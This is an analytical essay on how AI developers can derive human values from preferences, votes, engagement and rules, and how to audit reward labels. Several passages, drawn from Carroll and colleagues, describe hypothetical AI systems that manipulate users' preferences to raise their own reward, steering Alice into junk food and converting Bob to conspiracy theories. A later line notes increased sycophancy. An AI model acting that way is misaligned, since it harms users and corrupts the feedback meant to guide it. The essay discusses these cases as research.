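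Connie Rosati doubts that a fully informed self has this kind of authority. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, one objection is that a person may not care what her fully informed self wants. For example, someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to see how this hurts them. Her fully informed self would need that empathy to understand her situation, but she may not care what a more empathetic self wants. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of herself who loves chocolate would.

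Rosati's other objection, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), is that the adviser may be impossible. In some choices, such as between a religious and a secular life, each option would turn the chooser into a different person. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to be able to become either person, and it might then have no character of its own from which to prefer one life.

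Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that this adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He adds that her objections apply only to theories that require complete information. A theory based on what someone would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing might survive them. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu addresses a related complaint that such theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't guide her in deciding what kind of person to become. He argues for counting her personal ideals among those motives.

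The weaker theory is enough for testing most biases. A person can decide whether to keep declining small bets without comparing whole lives. But the endorsement has to come from the information, not from pressure by whoever supplies it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, instead soothes her worries about her health. Alice ends up eating badly and endorsing it, though she might have been horrified by this at the start.

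People may also endorse a tendency without endorsing its use in training an AI. A reader who upvoted a joke about tax law because it was funny might stand by her vote after any amount of reflection, but still not want an assistant to answer her tax questions with jokes.

### Mistakes and preferences

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others first received a mug and then stated the prices at which they would sell it. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the owners. This is the endowment effect, and loss aversion explains it if owners feel they are losing the mug while choosers feel they are gaining it.

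Being handed a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether the owners' price is too high or the choosers' is too low.

Many behavioural economists respond with preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker developed a version for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor fits prospect theory to the patient's earlier answers about hypothetical treatments, then removes loss aversion and probability distortion from the model before using it to choose. A program that accepts the 110-dollar bet on the man's behalf makes the same kind of correction.

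Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes each person's psychology contains a rational agent whose consistent preferences can be recovered. Their example is Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's feelings but has Einstein's intelligence and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he can follow his inclination towards the more prominent one without reasoning incorrectly. If rationality required him to have a fixed preference anyway, he would have to invent one, and it would make little sense to call it Joe's.

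Defenders of purification deny that they need to assume an inner agent. They can say that a person's other attitudes sometimes show that a choice was a mistake, for example when she cares about her health and regrets eating cake every time. This works for some choices, and Infante and colleagues accept that a household that overpays for identical electricity has probably made a mistake. But the owner of a mug may have no other attitude that settles what it is worth to her.

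Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid the question of what people really want. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the order of a list or which option is the default, which may affect a choice but which a planner treats as irrelevant to welfare. Then they define

$$x\,P^{*}\,y \iff \text{the person never chooses } y \text{ when } x \text{ is available}$$

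and count $x$ as better than $y$ only if this holds under every relevant condition. Suppose one student had both of the median valuations in the mug experiment. The mug is then better for her than 2 dollars and worse than 10, whether or not she owns it. At 5 dollars she would take the money as a chooser and keep the mug as an owner, so the criterion gives no verdict.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings are never circular, even if the person's choices are. They also prove that any other criterion that never overrules a choice settles the same cases or fewer. But the method gives no ranking where choices conflict, which is where a developer most needs guidance. It does let an analyst discard suspect choices, such as those made while the person's attention was impaired. Owning a mug isn't obviously an impairment, so discarding the owners' choices would require a separate judgement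 that loss aversion is an error.

Economists haven't agreed on that judgement, but some decisions don't depend on it. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, studied retirement in Germany, where many people stop working exactly at the official "normal" age. In their basic model, people feel working past that age as a loss of leisure, so they retire earlier than their other preferences favor. Raising the normal age by a year helps them whether this feeling is a mistake or a genuine preference. If it is a mistake, they benefit by retiring closer to the best time for them, and if it is a preference, they benefit because the same retirement date now compares better with the norm. But the value of paying people to retire later depends heavily on which it is.

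Taken literally, the model implies that the normal retirement age should be set as high as possible, but Reck and Seibold warn against this. The effect can change sign if people also feel losses of income relative to a reference point. Still, an AI assistant could sensibly apply this approach by acting on its own when both readings of loss aversion imply the same choice and asking the user when they differ.

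Readers rarely make a mistake by their own standards when they upvote an answer. Upvoting code that doesn't run is such a mistake, but upvoting a joke isn't. If a program then treats the joke as the most helpful answer, the developer who wrote that rule made the mistake.

### Why the tendency exists

People can lose confidence in a belief when they learn where it came from. If a man discovers that he thinks a restaurant is good only because its owner paid for the reviews he read, he has no reason left to trust his opinion, though the food may be excellent. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. It shows that the causes of a belief had nothing to do with whether it was true, but not that the belief is false.

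In 2006 Sharon Street applied such an argument to values in general. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people care about, such as their children's survival. Realists about value hold that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. If selection had no connection with these independent values, people's values could match them only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists could reply that ancestors who recognised what was valuable left more descendants. Street prefers a simpler explanation, that ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not such care was independently valuable.

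Some realists answer that a third fact connects selection to value. David Enoch argues that survival is at least somewhat good. Since selection favours attitudes that promote survival, it would have pushed people's values roughly in the right direction without anyone detecting value. Critics object that this assumes survival is good, which is one of the values whose reliability is in question. Street concludes that value depends on people's attitudes. On her view, evolution poses no threat of wholesale error, but people still need the endorsement test to find out which of their attitudes survive reflection.

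Suppose loss aversion evolved because losing a day's food could kill an animal close to starvation, while gaining a day's food only made it more comfortable. Loss aversion would then have responded to something important in that environment, but that origin would give someone with savings no reason to weigh a 100-dollar loss so heavily. It also wouldn't prove them wrong to do so. A woman who took up the piano to please her parents may love it now, and the origin of her interest doesn't make it less hers.

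The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people also use moral heuristics, rules of thumb that usually serve them well but misfire in unusual cases. One is to punish betrayal, which makes sense when a friend breaks a promise. Sunstein suggests that it misfires when people reject a car because its air bag occasionally kills someone and choose another in which they are more likely to die overall. Calling this a misfire assumes that only the total risk matters, and a buyer who cares how she might die could disagree.

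The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment where people use it, and that a simple heuristic suited to its environment can beat a more elaborate method. For example, people who have heard of only one of two foreign cities can guess that it is the larger, and they are often right because large cities get mentioned more.

Gigerenzer's account supports the upvote rule on some sites. If a programmer votes for an answer after finding that it works, the vote exists partly because the answer was good. But timing and humour also cause votes, so quality is only one of several explanations for them. Training also changes the environment, so the rule may work on answers that people wrote to help one another but fail on answers from a model trained to win votes.

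### Whether the verdict would change with what is valuable

A stand-in for value can be right by luck, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right in a room that happens to be at 20 degrees but can't show whether the heating works. The test is to imagine that what is valuable had been different and ask whether the stand-in would have given a different result.

The size rule fails this test. Suppose that nurses who use a medical assistant move to a busier ward and now need answers they can read in ten seconds. The rule still ranks the larger model's long answer higher, because the ranking depends only on which model wrote each answer. An annotator who knows what the nurses now need can choose the short one.

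Upvotes track value better while people are still voting. If a drug turns out to be dangerous, readers can vote for an answer that warns against it. But a dataset copied from the site a year earlier still ranks the old advice higher, and even a fresh copy may do so for a while. If the old answer has 400 votes and the warning has 50, and the warning gains ten more votes a week than the old answer, it will take 35 weeks to catch up.

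Loss aversion can fail to track value in two ways. First, it may not adjust when value changes. If the man becomes so rich that 100 dollars no longer matters to him, his reluctance to lose it should fade, but a program that always multiplies his losses by 2.25 will still count the loss as heavily as before. Second, loss aversion can change people's valuations when the value is the same. In the mug experiment, the two groups of students valued the mug differently although it would have been equally useful to both.

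Fresh judgements can also change for the wrong reasons, such as hunger, which doesn't affect a fixed rule. Infante and colleagues describe a study in which workers chose a free snack for the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, even though the delivery time was the same.

More seriously, an AI system can influence the judgements that reward it. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. The first theory loses the system 100 points by Bob's original standards. Afterwards Bob believes the theories, and each further one earns 100 points by his new standards. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions will convert him if it can act for more than two steps. Although Bob would judge afresh each time, his judgements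 would follow the system's influence instead of what was good for him.

Using only Bob's original standards would prevent this, but it would also lock in the standards a user started with. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each one either risked unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system's best option in many situations was to do nothing. A fresh judgement therefore passes the test only if the person is free to respond to what matters and the system hasn't shaped the response.

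### The case against learning from observed behaviour

Developers might do better to stop copying people's behaviour if it reflects errors, accidents and outside influence. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues against training AI systems, before deployment, to match observed human behaviour. Its objection covers both ordinary preference labels and the tendencies behind them. The paper favours what it calls prescriptive alignment, in which developers state in advance the principles a system should follow.

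They also argue that the people who provide data often choose to take part and may differ from those who don't, and that some influences on their answers never get recorded. More data of the same kind doesn't remove these biases. For example, a million upvotes still come only from people who vote. People also react to the systems that learn from them, so the population a developer measured may change once the system is in use.

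Rodemann and colleagues also argue that people are better at stating principles than at following them. Most people agree that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C, yet in experiments they often violate this rule when there are many options. One remedy is to work out what each answer implies and skip any pair that earlier answers already settle, which guarantees that the recorded preferences are consistent.

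But this procedure can hide a conflict without resolving it. Suppose someone would choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If the program asks only about the first two pairs, it infers that A is best and never learns that the person would choose C over A. If it instead asks about B and C and then about C and A, it infers that B is best. Consistency alone can't show which answer was the mistake.

Their main experimental example compares two methods of choosing words when GPT-2 XL, an older language model, writes text. DoubleExp scored higher on a measure of resemblance to human writing, by 87 to 83. Contrastive search scored higher on a measure of coherence and variety that researchers had defined in advance, by 90 to 82, and human evaluators found it more coherent in 66 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that sounding like human text is a poor proxy for quality, but weaker evidence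 against learning from people, because the comparison relies on people to judge which text was better.

Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that training on human feedback improved systems such as InstructGPT. They also consider the opposite view that any alignment with people limits what a system can discover. They mention that the Go program AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessor without learning from human games. This example doesn't extend to values, because the rules of Go define winning and nothing comparable defines a good answer to a question about how to live.

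Stated principles also need a basis. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that rational choice theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. A person can be perfectly consistent and still be cruel. The case against relying on observed behaviour is therefore strongest where people already accept a standard but fail to meet it, and much weaker for loss aversion, where the standard is in dispute.

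Ranking rules don't clearly belong to either side of this debate. A developer who adopts the upvote rule states a principle in advance, but the principle is to follow observed behaviour. The program can therefore inherit the voters' biases while appearing to apply a deliberate standard.

### Who gets a say

Even a rule that passes all four tests might not be a legitimate way to decide how an AI system treats people, because the rule's author decides what annotators would otherwise have judged case by case.

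Annotators have limited control. They choose between two answers that somebody else selected, usually under the developer's guidelines, and the people who later use the system may have had no part in the process. Forum voters have even less control, because they judged comments for one another and nobody asked them whether their votes should teach an assistant how to talk to strangers.

A rule is written down, so the people it affects can at least object to it before anyone applies it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate and agree on those standards. On this view, a rule could be more legitimate than a set of labels, but only if the people it affects can help write it and change it when it fails. Most ranking rules, however, come from a few researchers looking for cheaper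 training data.

For a personal bias such as loss aversion, a developer could let the user decide whether to correct for it. An investment assistant could first explain how much the user's caution costs over many bets. This would respect the user's authority over their own money better than applying a population average or a theorist's view of rationality. But the developer would still word the question, and the wording could affect the answer.

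## Measuring the stand-ins against what people say they value

The philosophical tests need someone to decide what is valuable. A developer who only wants to know whether a rule agrees with people can survey some of them and count how often it does. That count can be misleading, depending on which answers people see, how much they agree with one another, and whether anyone asks them again after training.

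### What a fair test needs

The test needs human judgements that neither the rule nor its filters have already used. ALMoST's second filter had learned from Stack Exchange votes, so testing on those votes would have inflated its score. Kim and colleagues instead used Anthropic's comparisons and had people judge the finished chat model.

An agreement rate also means little unless we know how often the human judges agree with one another. In *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), experts compared pairs of chatbot answers against a checklist of what the real user had wanted. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 57 per cent of the time, but the experts agreed with one another only 63 per cent of the time.

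Two people agree about 63 per cent of the time, but the best possible rule may agree with a person more often than that. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts and a share $p$ of people prefer the first answer. Two random people then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The best rule always picks the majority's choice, so it agrees with a random person with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. If every pair of answers splits people 76 to 24, two people agree about 63 per cent of the time and the best rule scores 76 per cent. If people instead all agree on 27 per cent of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two people still agree about 63 per cent of the time, but no rule can score higher than that. These are the two extremes, so the best possible score lies between 63 and 76 per cent. A developer needs several judgements of each pair to narrow that range.

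Developers also need to measure again after training, because optimisation pushes a model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, and these answers may be rare in the test set.

### Comparing sources of labels

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) took measurements before and after adding model-generated comparisons. They trained a base model on half of the human comparisons in a dataset of Reddit summaries. A language model then wrote 64 summaries of each new post, and the base model compared them in a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst. They added each of these pairs to the training data for a new reward model.

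The table shows, as percentages, how often each reward model agreed with held-out human comparisons and how often the summary it ranked first out of 64 beat an ordinary summary by the same language model.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Win rate of top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Plus two random summaries, ranked by the base model | 70.2 | 85.0 |
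| Plus best against random | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Plus best against worst | 72.5 | 90.4 |

In the third row, agreement fell while the choices got better, so a developer who looked only at agreement would have rejected an improvement. Pace and colleagues explain that a reward model has to rank the language model's own answers during training, but the held-out comparisons mostly involve answers unlike those. The win rates have a weakness too, since the judge was another model. It was trained on human comparisons, but agreed with ones it had not seen only 71 per cent of the time.

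They also prove that if the base model's estimated probabilities are never off by more than $\varepsilon$, a pair picked from enough answers is right with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. If the error is at most 0.1, that probability is at least 80 per cent. The error bound must hold for every possible answer, however odd, and picking extremes from a large pool tends to select answers that the base model misjudges. The researchers saw no sign of this with up to 64 answers.

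Adding these pairs helped about as much as adding the same number of human comparisons, and sometimes more. RLCD's opposite prompts and ordinary AI feedback helped less. AI feedback looked strong when GPT-4 was the judge, but the researchers say GPT-4 may favour models trained on AI feedback.

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, found a different ranking. In their own method, a language model writes one answer, then rewrites it to be better or worse in stated respects, such as accuracy or coverage. The instruction determines which answer is labelled as better. They trained four small reward models on each kind of data and tested them on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The table gives the four models' average agreement with those comparisons, in per cent. Training on human comparisons alone gave 74.3.

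| Source of pairs | Alone | Mixed with human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | 66.5 | 72.9 |
| West-of-N | 67.5 | 74.2 |
| Opposite prompts (RLCD) | 69.2 | 75.4 |
| RMBoost | 69.3 | 76.1 |

When used alone, every synthetic source did five to eight points worse than human comparisons. Mixing in AI feedback lowered the average, while RLCD and RMBoost raised it slightly. The gap was similar or wider on a set of human-rated answers to factual questions.

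The small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Most of the published percentages are exact multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the researchers tested on 256 pairs at a time. A one-point lead would then be a difference of two or three pairs. Each team also found its own method best. Shen and colleagues describe West-of-N as starting from AI labels, but Pace and colleagues mostly started from human labels, which may explain why West-of-N ranks lower here.

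The safer conclusion is that ranking by prompt predicted what people prefer better than ranking by an AI judge did, at least when models from 2023 wrote the answers and did the judging. AI judges have improved a great deal since then.

The 2025 and 2026 comparisons don't settle the matter. Geng and colleagues' 80.5 per cent measures agreement with GPT-4o, Curci and colleagues relied on benchmarks, and *Human or Synthetic?* changed both the kind of text and the kind of label.

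An AI judge can also miss what a particular user asked for. In *WildFeedback*, a language model wrote some answers to fit wishes a user had expressed during the conversation. GPT-4 often preferred the ordinary answer until Shi and colleagues showed it a list of those wishes.

### When behaviour and stated preference come apart

Some stand-ins are based on people's behavior. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people wanted to see the tweets the algorithm picked.

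In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered, for each one, "do you want to be shown tweets like [@author-handle]'s tweet?"

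Comparing against the chronological list separates the algorithm's effect from people's own choices. If someone follows angry accounts, both lists will contain angry tweets. But a user might also like the angriest tweets best and have no way of asking for more of them, so the survey question addresses that possibility.

The algorithm picked tweets that were more emotional and more hostile to political opponents, and reading them made people feel worse about those opponents. Participants did not prefer the political tweets it selected to those in the chronological list, though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm's list. Readers reported feeling happier after reading the algorithm's tweets, as Milli and colleagues had expected, but they also reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious, which the researchers had not expected.

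They also built a third list from the tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's politics. This part of the study was exploratory, and survey answers aren't conclusive, since people may say what they think the researchers want to hear.

A study of X (formerly Twitter) shows that the kind of behaviour matters. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users how important 19 values, such as caring and tradition, were to them. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. For each person, they then calculated the rank correlation between how important each value was to that person and how much the algorithm promoted posts expressing it, from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse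 order). They did the same for the posts that people liked, reposted or replied to.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that roughly shared their values, with a correlation of 0.30, and their likes and reposts also roughly matched their values. Their replies hardly reflected their values, presumably because people also reply to argue. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the feed then shows them more such posts, but they have not tested this causally. The rows on people's own behaviour come from only 961 actions by 149 participants. A replication again found a negative correlation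 between Democrats' values and what the feed promoted, and a slightly positive one for Republicans.

An upvote resembles a like more than a reply, which is encouraging for the upvote rule. Clicks and time spent are riskier. Treating a long conversation as a sign of good answers would sometimes reward bad ones, because users also keep writing when an assistant keeps failing. Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4 found expressions of dissatisfaction in 13,582 of 148,715 longer conversations with ChatGPT, and of satisfaction in only 5,447. About 87 per cent contained neither, so training on such reactions gives most of the weight to the few users who comment, especially those who complain.

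Epstein and colleagues found that a post's total likes matched users' stated values less well than the users' own likes did, and matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A forum score is also a total, so it reflects whoever votes most on that forum, and those voters may differ from the people who later use the assistant.

Neither study trained an assistant, and political posts probably provoke more reactions that people would disown than cooking questions do. Each developer would have to measure how often upvotes favour the worse answer on the forum they use.

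### Values that come from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model keeps some of the leanings of the language model it starts from. If a reward model trained on forum votes scores "freedom" above "love", the difference may therefore come from the original language model rather than from the voters.

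Christian and colleagues put questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to reward models and recorded the score of every token in the vocabulary. In earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma had scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama had scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. To see whether this was a general pattern, they tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success", concern individual achievement, and communion words, such as "friends", concern relationships. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower.

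The language models already differed in this way before anyone turned them into reward models. Christian and colleagues showed this with the idea behind DPO, in which the logarithm of the ratio of two models' probabilities acts as a reward. One can therefore ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Taken alone, this log ratio is dominated by words that neither model would ever say, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

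$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is a word's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. A word whose probability falls from 40 per cent to 10 per cent scores −0.35. A fall from one in a million to one in a billion gives a log ratio much larger in magnitude, but a score of almost zero. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

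The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between them shrank during the first third of training and then persisted. About 100,000 pairs removed most of it, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the others after that much training data. Two reward models by another team, trained with a method that preserves more of the original language model, differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 pairs.

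ALMoST's reward model learned from 13,687 pairs, far fewer than that. Any preference such a model seems to have could come from the ranking rule, the texts or LLaMA. To separate these causes, a developer could train reward models from two base models on two sets of labels for the same answers, then check whether a preference changes with the labels or with the base model. Accuracy on a standard test won't separate them, since all ten models in the study scored well on one.

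The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, although the earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones. Christian and colleagues did not measure how much the difference affects a finished assistant.

### Auditing a rule with 400 judgements

A developer can check a large rule-ranked dataset with a small human sample. Suppose she has 100,000 pairs. She draws 400 at random and has people choose between the answers without seeing the rule's verdict. They agree with the rule on 312 pairs, or 78 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the whole dataset is

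$$0.78 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{400}} \approx 0.78 \pm 0.04$$

or about 74 to 82 per cent. The size of the dataset hardly matters, and 400 pairs would serve as well for a million. Halving the interval would take 1,600. The formula assumes independent pairs, so 400 pairs drawn from only 50 prompts would tell her less.

To interpret the 78 per cent, she needs a second person to judge each pair. If the two people agree 75 per cent of the time, then by the earlier reasoning the ceiling is between 75 and 85 per cent, so the rule may already be about as good as any rule could be.

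The average can hide a serious failure. If the rule agrees with people on 40 per cent of the pairs in a tenth of the prompts, and on 82 per cent elsewhere, overall agreement is still about 78 per cent. That tenth might contain all the medical questions. About 40 of the 400 audited pairs would come from it, and people would agree with the rule on about 16. The resulting interval, roughly 25 to 55 per cent, is narrow enough to reveal a problem but too wide to show how bad it is. Estimating the agreement rate to within five points would take about 370 pairs from that tenth.

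If she divides the 400 pairs into 20 topics of equal size, the worst topic will typically show about 60 per cent agreement by chance, even if the rule is equally good on all of them. So she should choose the sensitive topics in advance, or confirm a low result with new pairs.

### Correcting the labels

The same 400 judgements can improve the training if the developer applies Xia and colleagues' correction, with the rule in place of the AI judge. Write $\bar\ell$ for the average DPO loss over a set of pairs:

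$$\mathcal{L} = \bar\ell_{\text{all}}(\text{rule}) - \big[\,\bar\ell_{\text{audit}}(\text{rule}) - \bar\ell_{\text{audit}}(\text{human})\,\big]$$

The first term uses the rule's labels on the whole dataset. The bracket is the change in loss on the audited pairs when the rule's labels replace people's. Over many possible audits, the bracket averages to the error the rule introduces, so the corrected loss is right on average.

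The correction comes entirely from the 88 pairs on which people and the rule disagree. Suppose the model favours the rule's choice in such a pair by a margin $m$. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ with the rule's label and $\log(1+e^{m})$ with the human one, which is larger by exactly $m$. Each disagreement therefore adds $m/400$ to the total, which pulls the model towards the human choice at least 250 times as hard as any one of the 100,000 pairs pulls it.

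This pull never weakens, so a flexible model could keep lowering the loss by memorising the 88 pairs. For models of limited complexity, Xia and colleagues prove an error bound in which the error from the human sample scales with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $n$ is the number of audited pairs and $\nu$ is the rate of disagreement. With 22 per cent disagreement, 400 audited pairs reduce this part of the error as much as about 1,800 human-labelled pairs would without the rule.

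In most of their experiments, they flipped 40 per cent of the labels at random and restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. In another experiment, a weak language model supplied the cheap labels and a stronger one stood in for people. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o mini preferred each trained model's answer to the comparison answer. In the last row, the stronger model judged the answers instead.

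| Task and source of errors | No preference training | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Corrected | All labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 47.8 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue, random flips | 44.0 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, weak judge | 48.3 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

The correction recovered about nine tenths of the performance lost to wrong labels when the errors were random flips, and about six tenths when they came from the weak judge. The weak-judge result better indicates how the correction would work with a ranking rule, because a rule's errors, unlike random flips, follow a pattern. But no person labelled anything in that experiment, and the model that stood in for people also evaluated the results. Xia and colleagues did not report what DPO achieves with only the correctly labelled fifth, so the experiments don't show how much the remaining labels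 contributed.

The correction would have trouble with the medical questions in the audit example, which would account for about 24 of the 88 disagreements. The model would have to learn from those 24 that the rule fails on medicine, even though thousands of medical pairs have the rule's labels.

It also cannot remove a habit that isn't visible in any single answer, such as the sycophantic agreement that became more common when Olmo 3 trained on its preference data.

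### Values these tests leave out

Asking people to compare two answers measures qualities they can judge immediately from the text, such as clarity, tone and errors they can recognise. Surveys like the one by Milli and colleagues add what people would like to see more of, and questionnaires like the one by Epstein and colleagues add their broad priorities.

None of these tests measures what happens after someone acts on an answer. A patient may prefer a confident diagnosis to a cautious one and learn months later that it was wrong. The tests may also leave out people whom an answer affects. If a user wants help spreading a damaging claim about a neighbour, the user's preference doesn't measure the neighbour's interests. Shi and colleagues faced a version of this problem because some users had asked for harmful material. They told the models to write safe answers whatever the user had wanted,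 which put the researchers' own standard above the users' stated preferences.

A quick answer to a survey can also differ from what the person would endorse on reflection. Someone may want more posts that agree with her politics and still think people ought to hear the other side. To measure these considered views, a developer could give people relevant information before asking them again, or ask users to judge an assistant's advice a month after following it. Each of those judgements would take far more effort to collect than a comparison of two texts, so an audit would probably include fewer of them.
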